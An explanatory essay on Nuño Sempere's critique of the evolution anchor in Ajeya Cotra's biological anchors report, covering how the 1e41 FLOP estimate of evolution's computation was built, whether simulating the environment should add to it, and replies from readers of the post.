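# Nuño Sempere's critique of the evolution anchor in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

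## How the report estimates the computation done by evolution

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster whose work the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute supported at the time, published *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* in 2022. He disputed an estimate, used in Cotra's well-known forecast of when advanced AI would arrive, of how much computation evolution performed on the way to human intelligence. The estimate is about 1e41 FLOP, or 1 followed by 41 zeros, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. It covers the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived but leaves out their environment. Sempere thinks this makes it a weaker upper bound on the computation needed to build such AI than people had assumed.

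Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) tries to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she said this would mean the economy doubling every two and a half years, rather than about every 25 as it does now. She wrote the report, which is more than 200 pages long with its appendices, at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of AI. She released it as a draft in September 2020 and described its estimates as "very much in flux" in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*.

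### The method and its six anchors

Cotra first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, then estimates when a developer will be able to afford it. The second estimate depends on three trends, which the research group Epoch AI describes in a guide to the report. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of about a million. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to a limit of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

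The first step is harder because nobody had trained such a model. The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra uses six quantities from biology as starting estimates and calls them biological anchors. She gives each anchor a probability of being the right guide to the minimum computation needed, and reserves 10% for the chance that all six are too low.

| Anchor | What sets the training cost | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
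|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to about age 32, adjusted upwards | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon neural network | A network of roughly brain size, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network of roughly brain size with only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon neural network | Feedback after hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
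| Long horizon neural network | Feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | | 10% |

"Horizon" here means how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. The horizon can be as short as a single word for a language model, but it is years for an animal under natural selection, because the animal has to live that long before it reproduces or fails to.

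Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most "subjective and fraught" part of the exercise, and that most of the criticism she had received was about them. The evolution anchor's 10% weight is the difference between two of her estimates. She judged it 80% likely that the long horizon anchor's amount of computation or less would be enough, and 90% likely that the evolution anchor's amount or less would be.

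### From nematodes to 1e41 FLOP

The evolution anchor assumes that human training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, so training a transformative model would take roughly as much computation as evolution did to produce humans. The lifetime anchor instead assumes that researchers can write down the learning procedure a newborn's brain already has. Evolution had to find that procedure, starting from something like a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons, and under the evolution anchor researchers will have to repeat the search.

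Cotra estimates the computation done by evolution by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the amount of neural computation happening at any one moment. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dates the first ones to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 2e16 seconds, which she rounds to 1e16. A few lines later she writes of about a billion years, and in the interview with Filan of 1.2 billion, but a factor of two makes little difference to such a rough estimate.

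The computation at any one moment is much harder to pin down. Her example is the nematodes, a phylum of small worms with between 1e20 and 1e22 members alive today. She assumes 1e4 FLOP/s (operations per second) for each. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so this fits the rate of roughly one operation per synapse per second that she uses for the human brain. A middling population of 1e21 worms then performs 1e25 FLOP/s. The seven billion humans alive in 2020, at 1e15 FLOP/s apiece, come to 7e24, which is about the same. But humans have been numerous for only a sliver of the period, while tiny animals have probably been about as common throughout, so she lets the nematode stand for the average animal over the whole of evolutionary history:

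1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Cotra calls these animals "ancestors", which is a little misleading because most of them belong to side branches that never led to humans. The sum includes them because natural selection was acting on all of them at once. The evolution anchor is 18 orders of magnitude larger than the most expensive training run of 2019, which used about 1e23 FLOP to produce AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft.

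### The distribution around the number

Cotra says that she had not looked into these inputs very thoroughly, and she treats 1e41 as the middle of a wide range. To get the range, she starts with a distribution for her uncertainty about the length of the period, the computation in a nematode, the average population, and how much better or worse machine learning architectures are than brains. She multiplies this by a second distribution with a median of zero orders of magnitude, which leaves the centre unchanged, and a standard deviation of about five, which makes a requirement of 1e36 FLOP unsurprising. She skews the second distribution towards less computation because she thinks that evolution's total would be enough and that a good deal less might be.

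For the lifetime anchor, by contrast, Cotra moved the centre of the distribution three orders of magnitude above the biological figure and skewed it to the right. She admits that by the same reasoning she could have moved the evolution anchor down. She didn't, partly because she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other and wanted to keep the report simple. The long horizon anchor was also already only three orders of magnitude below, and a larger shift would have made the evolution anchor the lower of the two. That would be strange for a hypothesis on which our methods are *less* efficient than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. She also expected some machine learning researchers to say that even evolution's total falls well short of what is needed. She disagrees with them but wanted the distribution to allow for their view.

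Cotra's other reason for leaving the distribution unshifted is that 1e41 may underestimate the computation done by evolution. The estimate starts with true neurons, so it omits any computation done by their precursors. And for early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She didn't quantify either omission, and described leaving the distribution where it was as "an easy fudge" to make up for them.

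Nematode-sized animals account for nearly all of the 1e41 FLOP, so any extra computation per animal applies to nearly the whole total. If simulating a worm's DNA took 1e7 FLOP/s, compared with 1e4 for its neurons, the total would be 1e44. The savings that researchers can make over evolution might or might not cancel an error of that size; the report estimates neither the savings nor the error. Cotra's list of omissions does not mention the environment, which is the omission Sempere raised.

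### Why evolution might be beatable

Cotra gives reasons to expect that designers could use less computation than evolution did. The number of worms alive at once depends on how many their habitat can feed, and 1e21 is probably far more than a search for intelligence needs. How far designers could cut that number without harming the search is an open question, but each tenfold cut would reduce the total computation tenfold. Natural fitness signals were also noisy, since a well-adapted animal can easily die of bad luck before it breeds. Designers could build artificial environments that test for exactly the behaviour they want.

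Her third reason is AlphaStar. Here she puts the computation of our ancestors at 3e24 FLOP per second, slightly below the figure in the main estimate. At that rate, AlphaStar's entire training run equals about three hundredths of a second of evolution. If machine learning were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. It is clearly more capable than that, at least at StarCraft. This comparison isn't decisive, though, because the anchor isn't meant to estimate the computation needed for a narrow skill.

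AlphaStar can only play StarCraft, a skill natural selection never favoured. The comparison is good evidence that gradient descent acquires particular skills with little computation, but weaker evidence about the general ability to learn new skills, which the evolution anchor assumes a transformative model must have.

### In what sense the anchor is an upper bound

In this debate, an upper bound is an amount of computation that would very probably be enough to produce transformative AI. Cotra puts about 90% probability on the evolution anchor's amount, or less, being enough with 2020 algorithms. She thinks 75% is defensible, but cannot see how anyone would defend 50% or less. Besides arguing that training could take less computation than evolution did, she points to the scale of the budget. With 1e41 FLOP, developers could train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those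 of 2020, on far more data than existing trends suggest it would need. Experts who doubt that machine learning will lead to transformative AI have mostly not considered training runs of that size, so their doubts are not strong evidence that one would fail.

The bound is softer than the single figure suggests. The 90% refers to the anchor's whole distribution, half of which lies above 1e41 FLOP. Subtracting that half of the anchor's 10% weight leaves a probability of at most about 85% that 1e41 FLOP would suffice. Cotra also makes the estimate conditional on researchers having the data and training environments they need, and elsewhere in the report she expects environments to take much less computation to run than the agents inside them.

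If training transformative AI requires more computation than the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that it will not arrive this century, which she calls somewhat conservative. This caps her probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 90%. Her estimate was about 78%, with a median arrival date near 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes that date as no longer plausible.

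On the evolution anchor alone, the chance by 2100 is only about 50%. The model caps algorithmic improvement for this anchor at five orders of magnitude, which lowers the median requirement from 1e41 to 1e36 FLOP. It also caps computation at about 1e24 FLOP per dollar. With growth of 3% a year, 1% of American GDP in 2100 would be about $2 trillion, which buys 2e36 FLOP. The budget therefore reaches the median requirement near the end of the century; *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the crossing at about 2090. Once the price of computation and the gains from algorithms have reached their limits, only economic growth can raise the budget further, and a requirement ten times larger would take most of another century to afford.

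### Karnofsky's use of the bound

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarized the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* in August 2021. He calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", because machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. He also uses it to answer people who think that human brains reason in ways no present-day AI could match. He argues that natural selection found whatever is special about brains, so someone able to rerun the whole history of natural selection should find it again. Even on this analysis, the report gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

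In a follow-up post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky grants that the report ignores factors that are almost certain to matter, and that transformative AI is unlikely to be built by the kind of brute-force training it describes. He values the report for showing which dates would be surprising. On its projections, developers could afford by 2100 as many computations as all animals in history have performed, so he would be "significantly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He puts the probability that it will have arrived at two in three, and has trouble seeing how anyone could put it below one in three.

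Karnofsky does not base that judgement on the anchor alone. He also points out that 80 years is longer than programmable computers had existed, and leaves plenty of time for new algorithms. He allows that suitable training data and environments might prove extremely hard to get. But his argument requires the 1e41 figure to cover more than Cotra's hypothesis does. She uses it to estimate how much computation training a model will take, on the assumption that this will be about as much as went on in animal brains, whatever form the training takes. Karnofsky argues that rerunning evolution ought to work because it has worked before, so his figure has to include all the computation that a rerun would need.

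## Sempere's argument that the environment must be computed too

Sempere agrees with Karnofsky that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans, and he thinks using as much computation as evolution did would probably do so too. He therefore finds the anchor especially persuasive as an outside view, which is a forecast based on comparison with a known case rather than on a detailed account of how the result would be achieved. He also doesn't dispute Cotra's neuron count. He hadn't checked the literature behind her comparison of worms with humans, but he found it plausible at first sight. He objects to the assumption that counting neurons is enough.

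A neuron's behaviour depends on the signals that reach it, and those signals begin with something outside the animal, such as a chemical in the soil. To compute what an evolving animal's neurons do, a simulation therefore has to compute what the animal senses, which requires keeping track of the world around it. Sempere gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go. Training it meant computing the state of the board as well as the inner workings of the network. The example shows that some environment must be computed, though a Go board takes almost no computation compared with the network that plays on it.

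Nobody knows in advance how to make simulated neurons fire correctly without also computing the environment. Alexey Guzey, who reviewed the post before publication, explained that leaving the environment out is tempting because counting only the firing of neurons, and not the information that animals took in, probably makes the total smaller by orders of magnitude. A simulator could ignore the world if it had a complete recording of everything that every animal ever sensed to feed to the neurons. No such recording exists, and one wouldn't help for long, because in a fresh run of evolution the mutations would differ, the animals would behave differently, and they would soon sense things that no earlier animal had.

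Sempere doesn't estimate how much computation the environment would add, but he thinks the error "could range many, many orders of magnitude". He asks what the coarsest world is in which natural selection could be expected to produce intelligent life, and how much computation it would take to simulate that world. He suggests that a forecasting organisation such as AI Impacts might study these questions, though he isn't sure the answers would change many estimates besides his own. Answering the first question requires knowing which features of the Earth made intelligence advantageous, and later attempts have made little progress. Once someone has specified a world, estimating the computation needed to simulate it is fairly ordinary engineering.

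### How expensive the world would have to be

Cotra estimates that simulating the neurons takes 1e25 FLOP per second of evolutionary time. Misha Yagudin, the post's other reviewer, suggested how much computation the environment would have to need, relative to the neurons, before anyone should worry. The environment here is the world that the animals sense and act in. Multiplying his ratios by 1e25 gives the environment's FLOP per simulated second, shown below, and the totals assume Cotra's 1e16 seconds of evolution.

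| Environment cost relative to neurons | FLOP per simulated second | Neurons plus environment, whole of evolution (FLOP) | Yagudin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1e24 | 1.1e41 | Within the model's precision |
| Equal | 1e25 | 2e41 | Concerning |
| Ten times | 1e26 | 1.1e42 | A mistake |
| Ten billion times | 1e35 | 1e51 | A disaster |

These verdicts are strict by the standards of Cotra's report, where the standard deviation for this anchor is about five orders of magnitude and a doubling is less than a third of one order of magnitude. But her spread covers errors in both directions, while including omitted computation can only raise the estimated requirement. That shifts the middle of the distribution upward, and a wide spread doesn't cancel the shift.

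Sempere gives two examples of how much computation a world might require, and both fall far below even the lowest threshold. The first is the video game Minecraft, whose recommended processor and graphics card can together perform about 5e11 FLOP/s. If the game uses all of that capacity and runs in real time, its world requires 5e11 FLOP per simulated second, and twenty trillion copies would require as much computation as the neurons. Sempere notes that Minecraft's requirement is very small compared with that of the neurons.

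His second example is a £1.2 billion weather-forecasting computer capable of 60 petaFLOPS, or 6e16 FLOP/s. It has completed its first full year of service in Britain, at about that speed, according to the Met Office's *A year of cloud-powered weather forecasting*. Sempere uses it to suggest that simulating a planet as large as Earth, with a complex atmosphere, might take vastly more computation than current supercomputers can provide. That may be true, but so would simulating the neurons alone. If the weather computer could only just simulate the real atmosphere in real time, the environment would take 6e16 FLOP per simulated second, less than a hundred-millionth of what the neurons need.

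Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated that Sempere's examples would add from 5e27 to at least 4e29 FLOP over the whole of evolution. The upper figure looks too low, since running the weather computer for 1e16 seconds would take 6e32 FLOP. Adding any of these amounts still leaves the anchor at 1e41 FLOP.

Sempere wasn't sure how finely such computers divide up the atmosphere, and he expected the land and sea to need more computing power. A newer simulation helps with both points. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) modelled the planet's atmosphere, oceans, land, vegetation and carbon cycle on a grid with cells 1.25 km across. They ran the ocean on processors that would otherwise have been mostly idle, so it added almost nothing to the running time. The model simulated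 92 days per day on about three quarters of Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that reaches 4.35e17 FLOP/s in a standard test. That works out at no more than about 4e15 FLOP per simulated second, less than a tenth of the figure for the weather computer. Simulating a whole planet at this level of detail is therefore well within reach of current supercomputers, and the computing power it needs is trivial compared with what the neurons need.

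The same work gives a rough idea of how detailed a simulated world would have to be before leaving out its computation mattered. Klocke and colleagues compare models by assuming that computation rises with the cube of the resolution. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the computation by eight, because there are four times as many cells and each needs twice as many time steps. If that rule held at much smaller scales, the environment would take as much computation as the neurons once the cells were about 90 cm across, and ten times as much at about 40 cm. Yagudin's "disaster" would come at about 0.4 mm. The rule is a crude guide at such scales, since it leaves the number of vertical layers unchanged and a weather model's equations don't describe what happens inside soil.

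Still, 90 cm is very coarse for a nematode. With 1e21 of them spread over the Earth's surface, there are about two million per square metre, so well over a million would share each cell and receive the same sensory input. The cells would have to be less than a millimetre across for there to be as many cells as worms. If every worm must have its own surroundings for evolution to work, and the simulator computes them by brute-force physics, then the omission Sempere points to is enormous. A designer might instead give each worm a handful of numbers for temperature, food and touch. Updating those a few times a second would take less computation than the 1e4 FLOP/s for the worm's own neurons. Sempere's argument depends on the brute-force simulation, or something close to it, and he doesn't say why evolution would require one.

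### What evolution computed and what a rerun would cost

In his summary, Sempere writes that Cotra underestimates the computation *used by evolution*, but his argument is about what somebody *repeating* evolution would have to simulate. These are different quantities, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out, and critics of the anchor have generally not said which one they mean. Yagudin similarly found it unclear whether Cotra has in mind a simulation of the whole of evolution when she writes that our methods should be about as efficient as natural selection.

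Shulman and Bostrom (2012) wrote in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", whereas anyone who wanted one on a computer would have to simulate it. They had estimated the neural computation in our evolutionary past and noted that their figure left out bodies and surroundings, ten years before Sempere made the same complaint about Cotra's. On this view, 1e41 FLOP could be a fair count of what evolution computed and still be less than the computation needed to rerun it.

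*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that 1e41 is too low even as a count of what evolution computed. Within a single lifetime it makes sense to count only neurons, because learning happens in the brain and each computation there improves it on average. Natural selection improves the DNA that specifies the brain through the animal's survival and reproduction, which also depend on its heart, its gut and the weather. Neural computation therefore has no special place in the process, and a proper count would include everything else, down to the molecules.

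I find no fault with the biology here, but the conclusion treats every physical process as a computation.

Ahuja and Schmidt see no easy way to convert an environment into FLOP, because it was not generated by operations on information. The computation needed for a rerun is better defined, since it is whatever the people running the simulation would have to use. Karnofsky's version of the bound also depends on this quantity.

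A rerun of evolution need not copy the Earth, however. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment most like nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. They think a world designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would plausibly be more efficient, and that testing an animal's competence could plausibly take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a natural lifespan. AI programs already learn in very abstract settings, such as games and symbolic mathematics. Simulating the environment with complete microphysical accuracy would take an infeasible amount of computation, but they see little reason to require it.

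This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a rerun needs a realistic planet, but it weakens the bound in another way. The evolution anchor appeals to people like Sempere because they can accept it without a theory of intelligence. Each simplification of the world makes the procedure less like the one that produced intelligence, and more dependent on judgement about what intelligence requires. Ahuja and Schmidt dropped Sempere's first question partly for this reason. Answering it might mean simulating a smaller world with a smaller population, which would also lower the neural total, but the result would then rest on speculation about what would have been enough for evolution to succeed, rather than on what it actually took.

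### How far the forecast should move

Sempere recommends small updates. He suggests that readers shift their timelines slightly later and be slightly less confident in the argument of Karnofsky's "most important century" series, which depends heavily on advanced AI arriving this century. He also suggests that they view the Patient Philanthropy Project slightly more favorably. The project is a plan to invest charitable money for the long term, and Sempere thinks it is more or less based on the assumption that such AI is not coming soon. Finally, he wants readers to consider whether people find arguments for short timelines more often than arguments for long ones, and how closely anyone has scrutinized Open Philanthropy's reports. He hadn't given much thought to how large that last update should be.

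For the others, he suggests something between 0.1% and 10%. The low end is for people who track their timelines carefully in a spreadsheet and don't much care about the evolution anchor, but want to update a little to avoid confirmation bias. The high end is for people who greatly preferred Cotra's forecast to those of Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, two other Open Philanthropy researchers, and who now shift all the weight she gave the evolution anchor to much longer timelines.

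The result is similar in Cotra's model, though the high end is about half of Sempere's figure. The evolution anchor has 10% of the weight and about a 50% chance of being affordable by 2100. If simulating the environment takes so much compute that this chance falls to zero, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 drops by 10% of 50%, or 5 percentage points, from about 78% to 73%. The other half of the anchor's weight was already on dates after 2100, so moving it later doesn't change that probability.

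Accepting this argument would hardly change the report's median forecast. *Examining Evolution* estimates that 30 years of progress would give developers about 1e13 times as much computation as the largest projects of 2020, counting better algorithms. Those projects used about 1e23 FLOP, so developers would have the equivalent of 1e36 FLOP by 2050. That is five orders of magnitude, or about one standard deviation, below the anchor's median, so the chance that it would be enough is roughly one in six. At 10% weight, the anchor contributes less than two percentage points to the forecast for 2050. Epoch AI gives the overall probability as 47% by 2050 and 50% by 2052, a gain of about one and a half points a year, so removing the anchor's contribution would delay the median by little more than a year. Discussion has since moved to much earlier dates, which makes a delay of that size matter even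 less.

The effect is ten times larger for somebody who relies on the bound alone. Karnofsky uses the bound to answer sceptics who have no reason to accept the neural network anchors, which assume that a big enough network with enough training would work. The evolution anchor may therefore be the only part of the report that moves them. Their probability of transformative AI by 2100 starts at about 50%. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, it falls to about 48% if the environment takes as much compute as the neurons, and to about 42% if it takes ten times as much. At ten billion times as much, it falls to a few per cent.

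Sempere is nearly such a reader himself. He calls the bound "personally important" and says that people who cared mostly about the evolution anchor could update by much more than 10%. Whether they should depends on his first research question. If a world like Minecraft, or a planet simulated in kilometre-wide cells, were detailed enough, their 50% would not change.

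## Replies from readers of the post

The post drew 40 comments, including Sempere's own replies. Several readers thought a simulated world would take little computation, or that Cotra had already dealt with the matter. A few thought the omission was larger than Sempere had suggested. The longest argument was about whether the critique should change a forecast.

### Cotra's passage on training environments

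One commenter pointed out that Cotra had considered the question elsewhere in her report, in discussing whether training data or environments might delay progress. She writes that all her anchors assume that nearly all the computation in training goes into running the model, and very little into running its environment. She thinks this is clearly right for a model that handles only text, code, images, audio or video, because its "environment" is a string of words or pixels that takes almost no computation to supply. She adds that some abstract mathematical environments might also take little computation to run and still support very intelligent agents. She thinks such data and environments will probably be enough to train a transformative model, though she isn't confident.

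She is less sure about a model that has to learn by trial and error in a rich simulated world, with complex physics or other creatures. Even then, she expects the model to use most of the computation. Her evidence comes from video games, where the agent and the game engine use similar amounts. The agents still play imperfectly, so developers can improve them by making them larger, without making the game more elaborate. If several agents have to interact, they can all be copies of one model.

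Winter (2021), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Video Games*, attributes 30% of the cost of training OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, to the processors that ran the game. If computation was split similarly, simulating the environment took a little over 40% as much computation as the agent, and the same ratio would raise the evolution anchor from 1e41 to about 1.4e41 FLOP. Winter blames most of this cost on inefficient simulators, which nobody had optimised to run many copies of a game at once, without a display and much faster than real time. He expects that competent programmers could cut it to a small fraction for most games.

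For her neural network anchors, Cotra calculates the training requirement with a formula that leaves the environment out:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the computation the model does per second of experience, H is the horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α describe how training data grows with P. The evolution anchor doesn't use this formula, but it has the same gap, because Cotra takes the anchor's total directly from animal brains.

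Sempere agreed that the passage discusses his concern but doubted that it refutes it. He quoted two of Cotra's sentences, one about low-compute environments being sufficient and one about the model accounting for most of the compute in a rich world, and said neither sounded hugely confident. He didn't hold this against her, since the report was already long, but he was unhappy that people might treat the anchor as an actual upper bound when it depends on such a tentative assumption.

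The hedges weaken the bound less than he suggests, because Cotra needs only one of the two claims to be true. Suppose each independently has a 70% chance. There is then a 91% chance that environments needing little compute are enough, or that the model uses most of the compute anyway. Even if the bound always failed when both claims were false, her 90% confidence in it would fall only to about 82%. But this argument supports a forecast about training models by whatever method works. The possibility of training on text doesn't support the bound for someone who trusts it because evolution has already succeeded once.

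Another commenter thought Cotra's assumption was reasonable for the lifetime and neural network anchors, which involve training environments like today's, but much harder to justify for the evolution anchor. Someone replied that the evolution anchor involves more total computation but doesn't necessarily devote a larger share of it to the environment, since training on that scale might mean playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time. The commenter agreed that both scenarios were plausible and that choosing between them would take more evidence.

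Eli, who had commented privately on an earlier draft and posted the comments at Sempere's request, thought the concern was fair. Eli wanted Sempere to engage more with Cotra's reasons for expecting to beat evolution, and thought Sempere had played down how much weight other people put on the anchor. Eli gave the example of Karnofsky, who emphasises it as an upper bound. Sempere remembered a couple of occasions when people had used the anchor that way, but hadn't been sure how common this was. He took Eli's comment as a sign that people did use it that way.

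### Fitting a detailed world into the budget

One commenter tried to show that the existing budget has room for a detailed world. The neurons take 1e25 FLOP per simulated second, so the commenter allowed the environment 4e24 and called that a rounding error. It is a fairly large one by Yagudin's standards, somewhere between his "within the model's precision" and "concerning". The Earth's surface covers about 5e14 square metres:

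4e24 FLOP/s ÷ 5e14 square metres = 8e9 FLOP/s per square metre

That is roughly 1e10 FLOP/s per square metre, or 1e12 FLOP/s for a 10 by 10 metre square. The commenter compared this to a high-end graphics card and thought it would probably be enough to handle the square's physics and graphics. Each square would also get more computing power than Sempere estimated for Minecraft.

The answer is very different if every worm gets a graphics card of its own, even a modest one of 1e11 FLOP/s.

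| Who or what gets a computer | Number | FLOP/s for each | Environment, FLOP per simulated second | Neurons plus environment, whole of evolution (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 10 by 10 metre square | 5e12 | 8e11 | 4e24 | 1.4e41 |
| Each worm | 1e21 | 1e11 | 1e32 | 1e48 |
| Each human-sized animal | 1e10 | 4e14 | 4e24 | 1.4e41 |

Giving every worm a card adds seven orders of magnitude to the total. The commenter didn't think worms mattered that much and preferred to give a card to each human-sized animal. Each of these ten billion animals would then have enough computing power for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

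Dismissing the worms while keeping the rest of the estimate is hard, though, because they supply nearly all the neural computation in the 1e41 FLOP, and early in the period there were no large animals for natural selection to work on. If a simulator has to run the worms' neurons, it also has to give them something to sense, but that doesn't take a graphics card's worth of computation for each worm. Dividing 4e24 FLOP/s among 1e21 worms leaves 4,000 FLOP/s for each, enough for a handful of sensory readings ten times a second. The budget therefore covers a crude world for the worms or a detailed one for large animals, but not a detailed world for everything alive.

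The commenter suggested saving computation by simulating a planet a tenth of Earth's size with a larger habitable share, and by concentrating the computation wherever the animals were. Designing the whole simulation better might save six orders of magnitude, which would bring even the version with a card per worm down to 1e42 FLOP. The commenter also thought Cotra's error bars were wide enough that another three orders of magnitude would not change the forecast much. That is true of her overall forecast, but under the evolution anchor alone, adding three orders of magnitude would cut the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from about 50% to about 27%.

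Sempere wasn't sure the world could be divided so neatly. Animals, water and air cross from one square to the next, so neighbouring computers would have to keep exchanging information. He wondered whether the world could instead be a series of closed rooms. Weather models already handle exchanges between neighbouring regions. For example, the planetary simulation by Klocke and colleagues divides the Earth among the processors of a supercomputer.

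He accepted the idea of concentrating computation around the animals but worried about keeping the world consistent. If a valley stands empty for a thousand years, the next animal to enter it should find a landscape that has changed in that time. The simulator must either keep updating the valley or work out later what would have happened there, and storing the details of every empty region takes memory, which a count of FLOP doesn't include.

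### Elapsed time and simulation efficiency

Sempere said he might be less worried about the number of operations than about how many could run at the same time. Each generation has to live before the next one can, so with more computers a simulator could run more animals at once but couldn't start later generations any earlier. At the 92 simulated days per day that Klocke and colleagues reached, 600 million years of evolution would take about 6.5 million years to simulate. Finishing in 30 years would require the simulation to run 20 million times faster than real time.

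In a footnote, Cotra raises a similar difficulty about the long horizon anchor. A model that learned at human speed would take too long to train, so she expects that developers would have to run it thousands of times per second and speed up its environment to match.

The commenter who had made the calculation agreed that a rerun of evolution would take an enormous amount of time but didn't think this mattered. They argued that the rerun is a thought experiment about whether a given amount of computation would be enough, and that if it is 90% likely to be enough, then 90% of the probability belongs at or below that amount. Sempere replied that the amount of computation would then no longer predict a date, because developers would also have to be able to use it. The commenter largely conceded this, saying that this part of the forecast would move later if the computation became affordable around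 2090 but took dozens of years to run.

Another commenter, Rohin, pointed out that the calculation depends on whether simulations become more efficient as quickly as learning algorithms do. Cotra based her estimates of algorithmic progress on measurements of machine learning, and Rohin saw little reason to expect the same gains in simulating a world. In one such measurement, cited by Winter, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, but that result does not make weather or soil easier to simulate.

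This objection is more serious than it first appears. In Cotra's model, better algorithms eventually lower the neural requirement by five orders of magnitude, to 1e36 FLOP. If the environment gets none of that improvement, the commenter's "rounding error" stays at 4e40 FLOP, 40,000 times the compute needed for the neurons. Cotra projects a compute budget of only about 2e36 FLOP for 2100. For somebody relying on this anchor, the chance that this budget would be enough falls from about a half to roughly one in five.

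This applies less if the improved algorithm learns from fewer generations, because that reduces the compute needed for the environment as well as the neurons. Making each network more efficient to run reduces only the neural compute. A coarse simulated world would also avoid the problem, since simulating a planet in kilometre-wide cells would take about 4e31 FLOP over the whole of evolution, far below the neural requirement even after all five orders of magnitude of improvement.

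### Doing without a rich world

One commenter was "entirely unconvinced" that the environment was a relevant concern. They argued that developers can get training data with almost no computation, and don't need to simulate a complex environment if data can take its place. When developers do need a simulation, they can model surroundings and other agents with much less computation than these required in nature.

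Sempere didn't disagree with either claim but thought the second was a matter of degree. Many agents acting on one another and on a shared world would be harder to run in parallel. He had also found it hard to estimate the minimum complexity of an environment that could give rise to intelligent life, and asked for ideas for bounding it. The commenter replied that the two mostly agreed, and had objected because the post seemed to skip the possibility entirely.

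Another commenter argued that data is a poor substitute for an interactive environment. An agent in a simulation can see the results of its own actions, whereas a recording shows only the results of someone else's. To replace the simulation with data, developers would have to anticipate the agent's choices and record a response to each, which amounts to building a lookup table. With ten possible actions at every step, twenty steps give 1e20 different sequences. AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert players, then improved further by playing simulated games against itself, and its successor skipped the imitation. The commenter still found it plausible that the environment could be simple enough for most of the computation to happen inside the AI.

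The sceptical commenter answered that AlphaGo shows that an agent may need a simulated environment, but gives little evidence about how rich that environment has to be. Self-play can also create complexity with little computation, because running a model takes much less computation than training it. The opponent improves along with the agent, while the rules and the board stay the same. The commenter agreed, however, that somebody would have to defend the claim that this is enough.

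Self-play also shows that Cotra's total already includes part of an animal's environment. Predators, prey and rivals are among the most demanding things an animal has to deal with, and the 1e41 FLOP include the computation in their nervous systems. The total omits their bodies and the physical world where they meet.

Another commenter doubted that copies of one agent in a video game could match the complexity of many species evolving together, and recommended the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's work on environmental complexity and the evolution of cognition. They also mentioned the extended mind thesis, the view that the body and the outside world form part of an animal's mental processes, which implies that counting only the computation in brains leaves out some of the thinking. The commenter didn't expect AI developers to need any of this. But a generous upper bound based on evolution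 is justified because evolution produced intelligence at least once, so the estimate should include whatever evolution had, rather than assume that the complications were irrelevant.

This is the best answer to the sceptics in the thread. If text and simple games are enough, the evidence for that comes from machine learning, and the history of life adds little.

### Ways the total could be larger still

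One commenter pointed out that simple organisms do a great deal of computation in cells other than neurons, and solve fairly complex optimisation problems that way. Sempere's division between neurons and environment puts all of this in the environment. It is easy to overlook there because readers tend to take "environment" to mean simulated physics, when it also includes immune systems. If simulating the rest of a worm's body took ten times as much computation as simulating its neurons, the anchor would rise to 1.1e42 FLOP, excluding the computation needed to simulate the soil around it.

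Another commenter worried that a single rerun of evolution might fail because intelligence could be an unlikely outcome, in which case developers would have to repeat the simulation many times. If one run in a thousand succeeded, they would need about 2,300 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, which would take 2.3e44 FLOP for the neurons alone. Sempere assumes that a rerun would have a high chance of working. The only evidence for this is that evolution succeeded on Earth, but any observers would find that it had succeeded on their planet, however unlikely that was.

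One commenter objected to these additions, arguing that human designers can be more efficient than natural selection, so the savings might outweigh the computation needed for the environment. Sempere agreed that designers could do better, but replied that Cotra hadn't estimated the computation evolution took and then adjusted it for human ingenuity. Cotra had also already counted the expected savings as offsetting the DNA and the precursors of neurons that she left out, so using them to offset the environment too would count them twice.

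### The dispute over whether the anchor matters

The commenter who had calculated that simulating a detailed world was computationally feasible gave Rohin two reasons why the efficiency of simulations didn't undermine Cotra's report. First, the commenter expected nobody to get close to using as much compute as evolution did, so how quickly that amount came within reach mattered only in forecasts with very long timelines. Second, Cotra's spreadsheet lets users choose a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor.

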